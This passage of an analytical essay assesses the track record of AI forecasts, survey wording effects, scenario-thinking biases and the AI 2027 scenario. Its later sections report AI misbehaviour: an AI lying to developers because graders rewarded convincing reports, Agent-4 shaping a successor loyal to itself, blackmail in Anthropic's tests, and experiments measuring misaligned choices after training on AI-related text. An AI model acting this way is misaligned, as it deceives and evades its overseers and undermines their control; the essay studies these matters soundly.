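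The survey also found that participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately over one year as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that people can expect AGI late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real work. Another year of benchmark results therefore can't settle the disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

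The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The 48% hit rate is hard to judge because the predictions have no probabilities attached, and anyone could get a higher rate by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

With half credit for partial successes, these forecasters scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% on geopolitics, though the second figure rests on only four predictions. Many of their misses were events that happened later than they predicted. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Scenarios that give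 dates for a sequence of events are especially prone to such timing errors.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

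| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. By early 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey were predicting benchmark results about right. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises, but the AI Digest survey also attracted a very different group of people, who already expected fast progress.

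The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress would therefore have corrected the AI errors but made the climate ones worse.

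Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

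This is a mild point in favour of forecasts that start from METR's time horizons, which also extend a trend. It supports the plain exponential more than the superexponential versions, because the simple rule has no term for acceleration. It also suggests some caution about scenarios, because a median helps only when people make different mistakes, and scenarios usually come from a handful of people who have talked to each other for months.

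FRI compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found no meaningful correlation. Readers therefore can't settle the argument about AI risk by siding with whoever has the better record, since people with equally good records hold opposite views. The result doesn't prove that short-term skill fails to carry over to long-term questions, because nobody knows the right answers about 2100 yet.

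More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

A more recent test comes from FRI's panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, alongside superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the spring of 2026 the best AI system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The survey was still open on 8 May when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). About 84% of the growth that the median expert expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

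The forecast may still look accurate at the end of the year. METR's tasks are too short to measure much stronger systems, and METR has added none to its chart since May. If the official figure stays near three hours, it will be because measurement stopped while AI kept improving.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that in another round, the panel's median forecasts for AI research skills were low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030. FRI plans to check whether the forecasters who prove most accurate on such questions hold different views on other topics.

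### How wording moves the date

The largest survey of AI researchers produced two dates, 69 years apart, for nearly the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When they were asked the same about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

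Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job at about the time they can do every task.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think of obstacles to automation.

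A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the year by which they thought the chance of machines mastering every task would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance for fixed numbers of years, such as 10 or 20, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years. The same survey can therefore yield 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on how the question is worded.

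People find very small probabilities even harder to estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an FRI study in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events, the median was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. Answers that vary this much with the question's format can hardly reflect settled beliefs.

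Changes in forecasts over time are more informative than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same. The questions in 2023 were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The equivalent date for every occupation went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and both dates moved much earlier. Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 replied, though most groups replied at similar rates.

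Some of the survey's forecasts already look too slow. Respondents put solving a Millennium Prize problem among the few tasks they expected to take AI longest, but three years later AI helped solve one. They also gave AI at least an even chance of building a complete payment website by 2028. By May 2026, the best system METR had tested could do about half of the software tasks that take people 16 hours, so that forecast was, if anything, cautious.

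In spring 2026, FRI asked its panel about a milestone that was easier to reach than either of those in Grace's questions. The AI had to beat 90% of professionals at most of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and could cost up to five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the date by which it becomes more likely than not is between 2050 and 2065.

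A different group of people thus gave a later date for an easier target, after more than two years of fast progress. When surveys give different dates, the gap probably reflects the questions and who was asked, rather than a change in how worried experts are. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the platform Metaculus was about 2033, using a less demanding definition than many.

### Older forecasts

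People have been wrong about when AI will arrive for a long time. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They couldn't score the predictions against the arrival date, so they compared them with each other. Expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", a line that Sarma and colleagues quote. Many forecasters predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

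If forecasters always say 20 years, their date should move one year later every year. Grace's respondents didn't follow this pattern, since their date for every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022 and then jumped 13 years earlier. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates don't fit it either. But 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the panel's 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. The questions differ, so this may be a coincidence, but Armstrong and Sotala's work is a reason to be suspicious of it.

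In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, and he argued that human thought accelerated in the same way. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his 1909 prediction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, starting from computer chips, expects humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. Adams's reasoning closely resembles the superexponential curve in AI 2027's first timelines model, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date. A single forecast, whether a bad one from 1909 or a good one from 2021, isn't enough to judge a method, but Adams's data also looked like a steady trend.

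Political forecasts are better documented than technology forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of probabilities from 284 experts over about two decades. The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, much as FRI's forecasters did later. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

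So expertise can help with 25-year forecasts on some subjects. Nobody knows whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons or forecasting borders. Building a bomb takes a long, visible industrial effort that a specialist can follow, and the growth of data centres is similar. Borders often change after sudden political decisions, and many events in AI 2027 also follow such decisions.

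### RAND's review

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND and found it immature for three main reasons. No forecast of AGI has resolved, so no one has a track record of predicting it. Outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the influential models or check them for coding errors. Good calibration on clear questions about the next year also may not carry over to vague questions about the next decade.

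The second complaint is the easiest to address, as titotal's critique of AI 2027's timelines model showed. Benchmarks also need outside checks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this at the time. The 24% starting score in the AI Digest survey came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's highest figure for the same model was closer to 19%.

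Sarma and colleagues also rank the signals that people use to judge when AGI might come:

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for better AI, but not enough |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws (steady gains from more computing power and data) | Medium | The pattern may break |
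| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter greatly |
| Effects on the economy | Low | Experts disagree, and adoption is hard to predict |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it has predicted anything. Language models also wrote most of the review's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. The review is more useful as a guide to the literature than as new evidence.

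The high rating for the shift toward earlier forecasts seems too generous. Surveys, prediction platforms and models have all moved toward earlier dates, but the people behind them read the same papers and react to the same product launches. The long run of revisions in one direction is a better reason to distrust the dates people gave in 2020 than to trust the dates they give now.

The low rating for specific dates is harder to dispute. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to treat such dates as tentative and prepare for several futures, as planners already do for wars and terrorist attacks.

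None of the six signals concerns how AI systems will behave, and the scored forecasts hardly cover it either. Grace and colleagues did ask researchers about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The researchers gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than even odds. Asked whether users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice, 61% of the researchers thought it unlikely. That forecast comes due in about a year, but it is not clear how to check it.

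## How detail affects a forecast's probability and its readers

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make the whole scenario more likely to come true, and almost always makes it less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. So a reader who finds every page of AI 2027 believable may still have good reason to doubt the scenario as a whole.

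Lifland's comments to AXRP about individually unlikely details show that the AI 2027 team accepts this argument. Whatever happens will include many unlikely events, so the low probability of the exact story is not a flaw in itself. But this defense applies to every rival story too, so it is no reason to believe AI 2027 in particular.

### Steps that depend on one another

A better reply is that the steps are not independent. Fast AI progress, for example, might make most of them more likely at once. Suppose there is an even chance that progress is fast, in which case each step has a 95% chance, or slow, in which case each has 65%. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now

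0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31,

almost three times as high as before. No amount of dependence could raise it above 80%, because a story can't be more likely than its least likely step.

This reply works only if the 80% is each step's chance on its own. If it is each step's chance given that the earlier ones have happened, it already includes the dependence, and ten such figures multiply to 11% however closely the steps are connected. In the example above, the tenth step has a 94% chance once the first nine have happened. People who disagree about whether dependence makes a scenario much more likely may just mean different things by "80%". Someone reading a story in order probably judges each event given what came before, so the lower figure, 11%, will often be the right one.

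Forecasters mostly claim that events will resemble their scenario, which is weaker than claiming that events will match it. "Resemble" could mean, for example, that at least eight steps of a ten-step scenario happen.

| Result | Independent steps | Steps that depend on fast or slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps happen | 11% | 31% |
| At least eight happen | 68% | 63% |
| Five or fewer happen | 3% | 12% |

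A scenario is far more likely to resemble what happens than to match it exactly, so the 11% figure is too low for a scenario meant only as a resemblance. But dependence between the steps slightly lowers the chance of a resemblance and makes a bad failure about four times as likely, because the steps tend to fail together.

To test a claim that the future will resemble AI 2027, someone would have to list the scenario's steps in advance, decide how late or how different each could be and still count, and set the number that must happen. They would also have to say which steps are essential, because a world that matched nine steps out of ten but had honest AI systems would look a lot like AI 2027 and contradict its main warning. Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded their own scenario, but they didn't set a score that would count as a failure.

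### Why a longer story can seem more likely

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a bare one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on this in 1983. In one, they questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in July 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. Tversky and Kahneman gave students similar pairs of questions.

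| People asked | Bare outcome | Estimate | Outcome with added detail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil use falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and use falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |

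The estimates are geometric means. In each pair, the second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that an invasion supplies a cause. People can more easily judge how well the outcome follows from the cause than how likely both are to happen, and the first judgement raises the second. Similarly, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee when the question added a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police.

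AI 2027 gives many causes and motives for the events it describes. A reader who doubts that an AI would lie to its developers may find it much easier to believe that an AI would lie because its graders rewarded convincing reports. That explanation may well be correct, and a good explanation is a legitimate reason to raise one's estimate that an AI would lie. But an AI lying for that specific reason can't be more likely than an AI lying for any reason.

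Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached through one series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. Many things could prevent an AI takeover, such as a war over Taiwan, a shortage of electricity or a mundane technical obstacle. Each looks improbable by itself, and few people write long, detailed scenarios about any of them.

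Some people who take the danger seriously also have this worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for decades, wrote in *Burdensome Details* that the effect might lead futurists to spin "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

A good objection to the Istanbul experiment is that nobody saw both versions of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland may have remembered a real danger that the others overlooked. If so, their higher estimate was the better one, and the added detail corrected a failure of imagination, which would be a point in favour of scenarios.

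The objection doesn't explain the experiments in which each participant judged both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticised this research in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, that many such errors go away when the question is about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men fell into each group, 65% of people made the mistake, but only 25% made it when asked how many out of 100 men did. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that judgements of frequency can also be badly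 biased. Collins has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach but much less for his attempt to discredit the original findings, and that assessment seems fair.

Given this dispute, readers of a scenario could ask how many of 100 futures with automated AI research would also have generals handing their decisions to AI. This at least draws attention to the futures in which generals don't. But the experiments used simple questions about men and heart attacks, and this way of asking may not work as well for events that nobody has seen.

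### Imagining without explaining

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely to a reader, even without explaining why it might happen. In earlier experiments, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have, say, joined the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made it seem more likely, even though people knew it was hypothetical. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event would be enough.

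In an experiment before the 1976 American election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win–loss record. In both experiments, students who also explained the event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

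The effect is real but doesn't occur with every kind of prediction. Later experimenters found it with other events, including winning a contest and being arrested. If it extends to AI scenarios, the story itself may persuade readers even if they skip the research supplements. Lifland told AXRP that the format was attractive partly because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Engaging readers is a reasonable aim for a warning, but the experiments suggest that doing so can also raise their probability estimates without giving them new evidence.

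### Scenario exercises for experts

Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts and found them poor, also tested whether scenario exercises would help the experts. Consultants sell these exercises as a cure for overconfidence, because the exercises make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. Tetlock had his experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

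Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to the economics site Econlib (2006). Every scenario had become easier to believe, and the experts had not lowered the probabilities of the others to compensate. An expert whose total was 158% and who gave one scenario 40% should probably have given it about 25% (40 divided by 1.58).

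LeCompte, in a review with the same title as Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more detail made the inflation worse. It was also greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and greater for specialists than for other educated people. The most affected experts were those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and question their own, even though they were normally the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, tended to dismiss the strange scenarios and so avoided the problem. When Tetlock pointed out that the totals made no sense, hedgehogs mostly returned to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had made during the exercise.

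The exercise's effect on accuracy is less certain. According to Econlib, accuracy fell because the experts raised their estimates for things that didn't happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence as limited. Scenarios had one clear benefit. Imagining how things could have turned out differently partly corrected people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as better than they were.

These results are a reason for caution about AI 2027, which is extremely detailed, describes enormous change and appeals to open-minded specialists. Reading several scenarios instead of one wouldn't necessarily help, since Tetlock's experts considered several. It would help to write down a probability for every outcome, including "none of these", and check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

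### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast can also change the events it describes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry came to treat the prediction, by then known as Moore's law, as a schedule. From the 1990s it published shared roadmaps, so that the makers of materials and machines knew what the next generation of chips would need and when. Each company also expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and invested accordingly. The forecast was accurate for decades partly because people organised their work around it, though this worked only because the improvements were physically possible.

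Forecasts of AI could also make what they predict more likely. An investor who expects automated research in 2027 has a reason to pay for data centres now, and more data centres make automated research somewhat more likely. A government that expects a rival to automate research first has a reason to hurry, or to steal the technology, as China does in AI 2027. According to RAND's review, models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. It is very hard to tell how much any one scenario contributes, because companies were already spending heavily for commercial reasons.

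AI 2027 could be self-fulfilling even though it depicts the AI race as a disaster, because readers can accept a forecast's dates and ignore its warning. An official might conclude mainly that superintelligence is close and that the winner of the race will dominate the world.

### Stories about bad AI as training data

AI systems learn from text on the internet, which now includes AI 2027. The researcher Alex Turner warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict writing about AI with bad goals may become more likely to develop such goals.

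AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to the concern that stories about misaligned AI could make models misaligned. It thinks the later stages of training, when developers reward good answers and successful work, matter much more than the text a model is trained on first. For example, Anthropic's Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. The group also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" and says companies could remove such stories from the training data if the problem turned out to be real. One reader objected that an AI in a situation unlike its later training might fall back on characters from the text it was first trained on.

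In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of short dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. An AI had written the dilemmas from safety texts. In one, based on the passage in AI 2027 where Agent-4 plans its successor, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

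| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by only six points, from 45% to 51%, on questions that closely matched them, and had no effect on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so both figures may partly reflect models that had no firm tendency either way. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the version with extra misaligned text did better than the one with ordinary text.

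Removing text about AI had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI matters. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the result can't be attributed to frightening stories alone. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would vary by chance.

The amount of text also matters. The extra documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the training text. A 50,000-token scenario would have to appear 110,000 times to match that. A popular scenario inspires a lot of commentary, but probably not that much.

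OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini, using some of the same documents. The documents again changed the model's answers to similar multiple-choice questions, but less than in the earlier experiment. After the model was trained in reasoning, the documents made no consistent difference to how it behaved in realistic conversations or as an agent. On some tests, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI cautions that it may have used too few documents or added them too late in training.

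Some evidence counts against the AI Futures Project's view that early training text matters little. In a forum post also called *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice's team reports that harmless extra training can undo some of the effect of safety training and move models back towards their earlier behaviour. Anthropic also thinks that internet text portraying AI as evil was the main source of the blackmail in its tests, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Anthropic's remedies included stories about AI behaving well, and Kutasov and colleagues found that these stories helped.

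The large body of writing about dangerous AI may influence models somewhat, but AI 2027 alone has probably had almost no effect. The experiments used small or medium-sized models, so the effect on the largest ones could differ.

### A warning that people heed

A successful warning can look like a bad forecast. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow AI development and no takeover followed, its dates and its predicted catastrophe would both turn out to be wrong, much as they would if there had never been any danger.

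Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that the warning is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger. If the warning is right, the chance of disaster is 60% if nobody acts and 10% if governments do. If nobody acts and no disaster happens, the reader should lower the probability that the warning was right to about 29% (0.4 / 1.4). If governments act and no disaster happens, the reader should lower it only to about 47% (0.9 / 1.9), because disaster was then unlikely even if the warning was right.

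Governments and companies spent enormous sums fixing the year 2000 computer date problem, and little went wrong. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, but the repairs may have prevented more failures. A fairer test is to look at countries that prepared much less. Some of them also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the alarm was excessive. There may be no such comparison for superintelligence, because one company's mistake could affect everyone.

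Forecasters can partly solve the problem by saying what will happen if nobody intervenes, as the AI Futures Project has done with its dates since August 2026. But this also gives them an excuse if the forecast fails. LeCompte lists defences that Tetlock's experts used after failed forecasts, including that an outside shock had intervened, that the timing was off, and that overestimating a danger was "the right mistake". An AI forecaster could use all of these after any new regulation. To prevent this, forecasters would have to say beforehand which interventions would count and how much delay each should cause.

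### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The best argument for scenarios, even improbable ones, is that writing one exposes assumptions. The AI 2027 team tried and failed to write a realistic ending with a longer slowdown. Lifland told AXRP that the hard part was finding believable international politics that would allow so much time. Someone who only recommended "slow down until it is safe" might never have noticed the problem. Readers benefit too, because they can point to the step they reject.

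For the same reason, it makes sense to use scenarios alongside forecasts rather than in place of them. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, a summary of a paper by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes that officials use scenarios to rehearse difficult choices and that a crowd of forecasters then estimate which futures are more likely.

The best experimental evidence that scenario methods help comes from a large forecasting tournament that began in 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report randomly assigning about 1,600 people to different kinds of training and ways of working. One group spent about 45 minutes learning to think through more possible futures. Another spent the same time learning about probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events and average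 several estimates. A third group got no training.

The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for people who worked alone. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

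Over the whole first year, scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. The scenario lesson also included warnings against predicting too much change and against letting probabilities add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done. So the experiment shows that a short course in using scenarios carefully can help a little, but not that reading a long, vivid story would.

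It also measured only forecasts, and none of these experiments tested whether people who use scenarios go on to make better choices. RAND's advice to plan with scenarios rests mainly on the experience of defence planners. A proper test might give some officials AI 2027, others a plain list of its assumptions with probabilities, and the rest neither. All of them would then manage the same simulated crisis, in which an AI's advice contains a planted flaw. If officials with the list caught the flaw as often as those who read AI 2027, the scenario's extra detail would be hard to justify as an aid to decisions.
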